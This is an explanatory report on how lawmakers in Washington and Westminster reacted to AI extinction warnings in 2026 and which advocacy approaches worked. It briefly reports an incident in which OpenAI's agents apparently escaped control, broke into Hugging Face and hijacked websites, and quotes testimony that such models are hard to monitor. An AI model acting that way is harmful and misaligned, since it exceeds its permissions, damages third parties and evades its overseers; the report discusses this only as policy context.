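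By July 23 the House had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a response to the incident. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The act would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers and set uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A bill this detailed usually takes months to write, so the incident probably explains little of its content.

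Then Congress went home for August. Several members called for hearings, and 20 representatives signed a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule some. On September 4, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that these requests had vanished, in one staffer's words, "into the August recess void." No committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. Members were busy with a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns, and Irwin judged that the new AI bills were making no progress.

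She wrote her article four days before the next warning, without knowing it was coming, so it is a valuable record of how little effect the incident had had by then.

### A resignation and its reception

On September 8 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, after a period at OpenAI, and he gave up his shares in the company by leaving.

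Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of its main safety teams, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

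Some people called Hubinger's post a blunder, and others called it marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But the estimate wasn't new. Hinton had put the risk at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action that week (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," said Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Others were more cautious. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had cosponsored a bill requiring an off switch in AI systems, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

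One senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee, rejected the warning. "I think he's wrong," the member told Solender anonymously, adding that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. The member still supported a special committee on AI, as the warning's supporters did, because it would save the member's own staff from having to study the subject. This is another reason not to infer politicians' beliefs from their positions.

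Senators also acted on the incident. On September 10 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, demanded that the company give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Five days later Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal program for evaluating AI systems. They wrote that recent incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They had introduced the bill a year earlier, so they were presumably referring to other people's doubts. Blumenthal's views had changed a lot since he asked Altman about jobs, but mostly before 2026.

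### Sanders's briefing and the Senate hearing

Before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had announced that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would try to ban superintelligence. The day after Coxon's post, Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing on September 16. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders's letter cited both the post and the recent incident.

The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) notes that no AI company was on the program, whereas the 2023 forums had featured technology executives. Bourgon and other critics had also spoken at those forums, so this contrast is slightly overstated. The bigger change was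 probably that Cotra could describe an incident she had investigated, while the experts senators heard in 2023 had disagreed about what might happen one day.

Tegmark said afterward that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), though he has campaigned on this for years and so has reasons to see progress. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill a week after the briefing, but they had announced it weeks before, so the briefing can't have inspired it. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules, and create a federal agency to oversee the technology. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes both sponsors as leading progressives.

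On September 30 Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI," which Altman declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots." He said researchers had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people can't read.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing at which nobody seems to have denied the danger, but senators argued about what China would do. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which censors the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause.

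By then most of the senators were discussing remedies. A witness who only repeated that AI was dangerous would have had little to offer Ernst or Peters, who objected that other countries might not stop.

### Trump's hoax and his task force

The people with the most power over federal policy were harder to persuade. On September 14 Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX." Johnson conceded that "AI is serious" but opposed a moratorium because of China. He also pointed out that the companies could slow down without a law if they wanted to.

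Two weeks later Trump signed an executive order and announced an agreement with the industry. The order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

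On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by December the force had given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and that the administration was in effect already requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model.

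This is a large change for a government whose president called the danger a hoax in September. There is no public evidence of what Trump now believes. He may have changed his mind, he may have wanted to calm voters before the midterm elections, or the companies may have asked for something they could accept. The meeting with executives came between the post and the task force, so it passes Collier's hoop test as a cause.

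### New bills after the election

In late November the news site Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their strongest models could not be safely released. Senators again responded within a day (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm," said Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year.

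By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now leads, relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
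- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. In July, one of the FRONTIER Act's selling points was that it would avoid different rules in different states. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill, has not signed on to the new version, possibly because of this change.

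A fourth bill, not among the three that Hashim and colleagues discuss, seems to have stalled. In September, sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating it, and Cruz said it dealt with biological and nuclear threats. Cruz had led the Senate campaign for the ban on state AI laws in 2025, so he may have become more worried about catastrophes, or he may still mainly have wanted a single national rule.

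### Which causes explain what

The OpenAI incident explains much of what politicians said, but not why most of them spoke when they did. Hawley's investigation, his letter with Blumenthal and the September hearing were all about AI agents escaping control. But for six weeks after the disclosure, requests for hearings were unsuccessful.

The timing fits Coxon's resignation much better. Irwin found Congress quiet on September 4, and Solender found it in a panic on September 11. Several members cited the insiders' warnings directly. But other events that week may also have contributed. Reuters reported on September 4 that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website, researchers then identified more such sites, and the Senate was about to return from recess.

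An insider's warning had achieved much less without an incident. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified at Hawley's hearing, left OpenAI because he didn't trust it to handle advanced AI responsibly, and was prepared to lose his shares. Senators wrote letters and held a hearing, but the reaction was far smaller than the reaction to Coxon. The 2023 statement had more famous signers than Coxon's post and also led to no federal law.

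Neither an incident alone, in August 2026, nor prominent insiders alone, in 2024, held politicians' attention for long, but the two together put AI on the agenda within a week. This fits well with Kingdon's idea that a focusing event holds attention only if it confirms an existing worry, though here the order was partly reversed, because the incident came first and the insiders then told politicians how to interpret it. Advocates noticed that the two worked together, and on September 16 a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies cited both the incidents and the whistleblowers in a letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). With so few cases, however, the combination could be a coincidence. Models had become far more capable since 2024 and voters more worried, which could also explain why politicians paid attention.

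Public opinion helps explain why so many politicians felt safe speaking up. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails on AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But Americans had been turning against AI for some time over jobs, electricity bills and data centers, so opinion can't explain a sudden change in the second week of September. It may explain why Johnson planned a House vote on a narrow bill about data centers while holding back on broader AI rules.

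Elections explain much of the delay. The House had only days left in session before November, and many Democrats expected to win control and write their own law in 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, wanted AI to be "one of our top priorities in the next Congress." Democrats take over Congress in January, so they have reason to publish ambitious bills now even if none can pass this year. Sanders says AI became a major campaign issue nationwide, and possible presidential candidates have started to present plans for it.

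The companies' support for rules had mixed effects. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the day after Coxon's post that the "AI policy window is open, for now," and that the company intended to use it. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said the industry's support made regulation "so straightforward." Johnson used the same support to argue that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

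The companies also preferred some rules to others. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that they would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). The Next Web points out that OpenAI was asking for requirements it says it already meets, while a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending against state regulation. Company support therefore probably explains the content of some proposals better than why politicians became worried. Industry lobbyists and campaigners such as ControlAI were also meeting lawmakers throughout this period.

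### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Daniel Schiff and his co-authors found growing partisanship on AI among state legislators. Among local officials, however, Republicans were moving toward supporting regulation in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be right, because people often support regulation in general until their party takes a position on a particular bill.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern about AI in Congress crosses party lines. Hawley, a Republican, worked with Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Sanders called for restrictions at the same event in September. But most of the members who responded to Coxon were Democrats, as were all the senators Mills quotes apart from Sanders, who votes with them. Two Republicans introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, but the only Republican backing any of the three December bills is Celeste Maloy of Utah,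 who supports the SAFE AI Act.

If this continues, a warning that persuades mainly one party could lead to a law in 2027 that the other party repeals a few years later. But Republicans still have a reason to support some rules, because a Republican administration is already demanding outside audits.

### What is law so far

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 |
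| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Trump's September order and task force | In force, but a president can end them without Congress |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposals |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban | Proposal |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation program | Proposal |

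All the measures in force are too recent to judge. SB 53 can't pass the ten-year test before 2036, and Congress could override it long before then. The executive actions are the easiest to undo. Biden's order on AI, which also followed a year of warnings, lasted less than 15 months.

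## Which ways of talking about AI risk have worked with lawmakers?

Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so to lawmakers. Some say it within the first few minutes of a meeting. Others start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs. A third group would rather place experts in government offices than send advocates to visit.

The most detailed record comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. Its staff told British parliamentarians bluntly about the risk of extinction, and more than 100 signed its statement. This is good evidence that politicians will sign such a warning, but nobody has tested whether a milder one would have done better. AI companies employ far more lobbyists than these campaigners do, though how much those lobbyists have achieved is hard to show.

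### The case for saying it openly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that companies racing to build superintelligence will probably kill everyone. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he complains that people who share his fears raise milder concerns with politicians because those sound more respectable. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping people out was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

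Soares thinks listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief, and take the belief less seriously. He also thinks they get suspicious when someone proposes a small remedy for an enormous danger. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to say much more plainly that it was about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect big companies from competitors. He admits the evidence fit both views.

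He also cites the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and when he wrote the essay, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it in public.

Readers argued with Soares in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, and that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected his stronger version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Another reader, arguing from the view that the risk is about 25%, said it wouldn't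 be honest to tell people only that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop," because a badly designed stop could make things much worse.

That reader's objection shows how bluntness differs from candor. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of catastrophe but talks only about Iran is holding back, while talking like Soares would be overstating the risk for someone who thinks the chance is 25%. Soares agrees that nobody should fake certainty.

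### The case for starting with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the public involved. People push away reminders of their own death, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also have trouble engaging with a danger unlike anything in their own lives, but they can easily imagine a teenager dying by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. The researchers would therefore talk about jobs and children. They expect that once enough voters care about AI, politicians will want rules that also reduce the larger risks.

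The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes the same side and adds that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. It also cites Seismic Foundation surveys as showing that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That fall is doubtful, because Trippenbach works for Seismic and his paper describes the concern as steady at around 60%.

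A gradual approach with lawmakers usually means making modest proposals too. The best example is California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 may still have helped by making SB 53 look reasonable.

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about children because the subject tests well is using strategic framing, and opponents have noticed. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay by a critic of these campaigns, expresses respect for people who sincerely warn of extinction, despite deep disagreement with them, but criticizes organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. The criticism is fair, because trust in scientists fell in one experiment when they hid an aim to persuade. It doesn't apply to the many people who sincerely worry about both extinction and children.

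### Working from the inside

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps place them in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks for a year or two. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes the aim as a steady supply of public servants who understand technology. Zelizer's trials give some reason to expect this to work, because legislators responded better to an intern with no stake in a bill than other legislators did to an outside advocate. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service.

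In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen such fellows through Horizon. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Three senators who led Schumer's work on AI each had a fellow, and Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

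Critics told Politico that the network was distracting Congress from present harms such as biased software. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that it would promote licenses that only the biggest companies could get. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies or select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms. The Senate offices that commented said either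 that senators made their own decisions or that fellows worked under supervision.

Politico also described an email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. The think tank had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Alstott had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. Alstott later testified in the Senate, and Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

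In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI (summarized in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). A letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website attacked this role and noted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The overlap is strong evidence that RAND influenced the text. It also counts against a hidden agenda, since RAND had made the recommendations in public testimony.

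This was faster than anything the open campaigners have achieved, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He might have done so no matter who wrote it, but the drafting gave opponents something to attack besides the policy, and the accusations have continued. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

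Insiders may also have to stay quiet to keep their access. Open Philanthropy is close to the effective altruism movement. According to a comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA*, the campaigner Holly Elmore wrote that many organizations in that movement won't fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could jeopardize their influence.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

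ControlAI had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it started approaching them in late 2024. By mid-May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

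She asked the parliamentarians to publicly support a statement about extinction risk, and one in three did. The number of supporters passed 110 in early 2026. By May 5 it was 125, including 93 at Westminster, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* By then, nearly half of those who weren't already supporters when ControlAI met them had signed.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, who found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. State legislators in Zelizer's study similarly followed their officemates.

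Before the campaign began, several staffers and members of Parliament told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." They were wrong, and this is the campaign's most useful result, because similar advice has led many advocates to avoid the word.

### What the signatures show

The statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signer can agree that they said this without sharing their view of the risk. The next part makes a stronger claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." The last part is a call for the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful AI. Mentioning the promise could give members of both main parties a reason to sign, since Labour members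 may want to remind the government of it and Conservatives may want to embarrass the government.

A signature therefore shows that a politician is willing to be associated with the subject, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is or guarantee their vote. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI. A year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He said that being scared wasn't enough and that he wanted to know what harm a law would be trying to stop.

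The parliamentarians ControlAI briefed had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. ControlAI also had no comparison group. To learn whether bluntness helped, it could have opened a random half of its briefings by discussing extinction and the other half by discussing jobs, then asked everyone to sign the same statement. The 2021 email trial with state legislators shows this kind of experiment is possible.

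Most of these figures come from ControlAI itself. Lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. But ControlAI publishes names of supporters, including a former minister for AI, and anyone can check them, so the number of supporters is more reliable than any explanation of why they signed.

Lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians. The most useful comparison is with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, and 412 members signed a motion. Signing a motion is an easier commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, but the Big Ask ended with Parliament passing the Climate Change Act in 2008.

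ControlAI hasn't got that far. Its supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. One of those MPs, Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The type of bill he used very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

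### A blunt message with a careful delivery

García Martínez starts by showing lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the names of the signers. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains why the signers are worried. She found that if she opens by saying AI could kill everyone, people ask "How so?", and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly.

She also brings opinion polls and newspaper articles, and uses phrases that a politician can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." She recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the rest to try out new material.

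ControlAI delivers its message in ways designed to persuade, although the names and articles it uses are real. The message itself is more candid. García Martínez tells other advocates not to lie or change their message to please a party, because people will notice the inconsistency. She also recommends that they be open about how certain they are.

ControlAI could be more candid about how uncertain the risk is. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably," which many experts would dispute. A House of Lords Library briefing describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as uncertain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. A candid briefing would include a figure like that.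 It might not weaken the case much, since few ministers would approve an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

ControlAI also made its requests gradually stronger. The British statement calls for binding regulation, and ControlAI's staff argued for a ban as parliamentarians learned more about the subject. Its success is therefore better evidence for being open about the danger than for demanding a ban at the first meeting.

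### A talk at Harvard

One small study of Soares's approach measured people's beliefs, which signatures don't do. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 of them estimated the risk both before and afterward.

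The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

This fits what ControlAI reports about newcomers, but the evidence is weak. The audience had chosen to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares helped write the study. People also answered right after the event, and much of the effect may have faded within weeks, as it did in the charter school experiment.

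### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated its approach with even fewer people in Canada, where one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further than the British one by calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Its supporters include several members of Parliament and senators, and one member signed on behalf of the whole Bloc Québécois group. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the work also led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Many of the witnesses the report names already campaign on the issue, so the hearings are better evidence that campaigners gained access to lawmakers than that lawmakers changed their minds.

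Progress in the United States is harder to see. By spring 2026 ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, and it says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. In its account of this work, ControlAI doesn't name any member of Congress who has signed a statement. Many more members began talking about extinction in September 2026, but Coxon's resignation and the OpenAI incident explain that at least as well as the briefings do.

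ControlAI refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a halt to building data centers. This keeps its message consistent but loses it allies whom a campaigner for gradual change would welcome.

### What the public prefers to hear

Trippenbach's team tested its theory on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important.

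Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a mass movement against extinction risk. But the test ranks messages against each other, so even the weakest might have persuaded many people. Each theme's average also came from just three messages. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different wording might have raised the average for extinction. In focus groups, people rarely connected worries about their own jobs with political action, so the winning theme is less promising than it looks.

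The test also took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. When details of the incident came out, the research firm Engagious was running focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script used in July relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

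In August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the incident, and both groups then found catastrophic risks plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, and they don't say how many people took part or who funded the study. Still, the result agrees with what happened in Congress, where a warning got much further once there was an incident to point to.

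The August script moved gradually from current problems such as jobs and data centers to the incident, then to threats to humanity, and finally to specific rules. Engagious also found in July that people supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. An advocate who only wants support for those rules may not need to mention extinction, but one who wants a ban on superintelligence probably does.

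Both studies questioned ordinary people. A lawmaker in a private meeting, unlike them, can ask for evidence and has some power to act on the answer. The executives' names that failed with American conservatives impressed many of García Martínez's listeners, though her list also included Nobel laureates.

### What the companies argue and spend

The industry's most common argument is about China. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, as saying that "AI doomerism" will make America "fall behind in the global AI race." In Congress, company lobbyists have often presented themselves as teachers. Lawmakers and lobbyists interviewed for ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* said this approach had worked and cited the lack of legislation as proof.

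In 2023, 460 organizations lobbied the US government on AI, nearly three times as many as the year before. They hired 2,136 lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. Two nonprofits that warn about human extinction from AI hired their first lobbyists late that year, and each spent close to $100,000 in three months (Borderlon, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*).

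The gap is even wider in Britain, where lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but they also decide which bills the government introduces, a power most of ControlAI's supporters lack.

Companies and investors also planned to put up to $200 million into two new super PACs before the 2026 elections, according to García Martínez. Super PACs are American political funds that can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates. They aimed to unseat politicians who didn't support AI development enough. That threat may frighten politicians less when voters are worried about AI. In a January 2026 poll of battleground Senate races, reported in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were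 more excited about its growth. The institute published the poll to argue for regulation.

The industry's side also has trusted advisers. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, has urged Democrats to regulate AI more lightly. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the institute's board, which it hadn't disclosed, includes a donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. As with Horizon, the financial tie is a good reason for disclosure but doesn't prove that money determined the advice.

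The lobbyists' influence is easy to overstate. Congress passes few laws on any subject, so it might have done nothing about AI even without them. Lieu's doubts came during a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others, but in 2024 he could also have pointed out that no AI had yet done what he feared. The industry has also lost some fights, including several over state AI laws. Companies that want one national standard need Congress to pass a law, so inaction by Congress hurts them too.

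### What they say in private

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, asked the Senate to require licenses for the most powerful AI models. A month later TIME published documents, obtained from the European Commission, showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company had argued in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions don't plainly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licenses only above a certain level of capability. But the documents were relevant to senators who had heard him ask for regulation.

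Other companies openly disagreed with Altman. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners." OpenAI's 2026 requests for federal rules don't necessarily conflict with its president's spending against state rules, because an executive can sincerely want a single national standard. That sincerity would be easier to judge if outsiders knew what company lobbyists say in meetings. British records list who met a minister, but not what they asked for.
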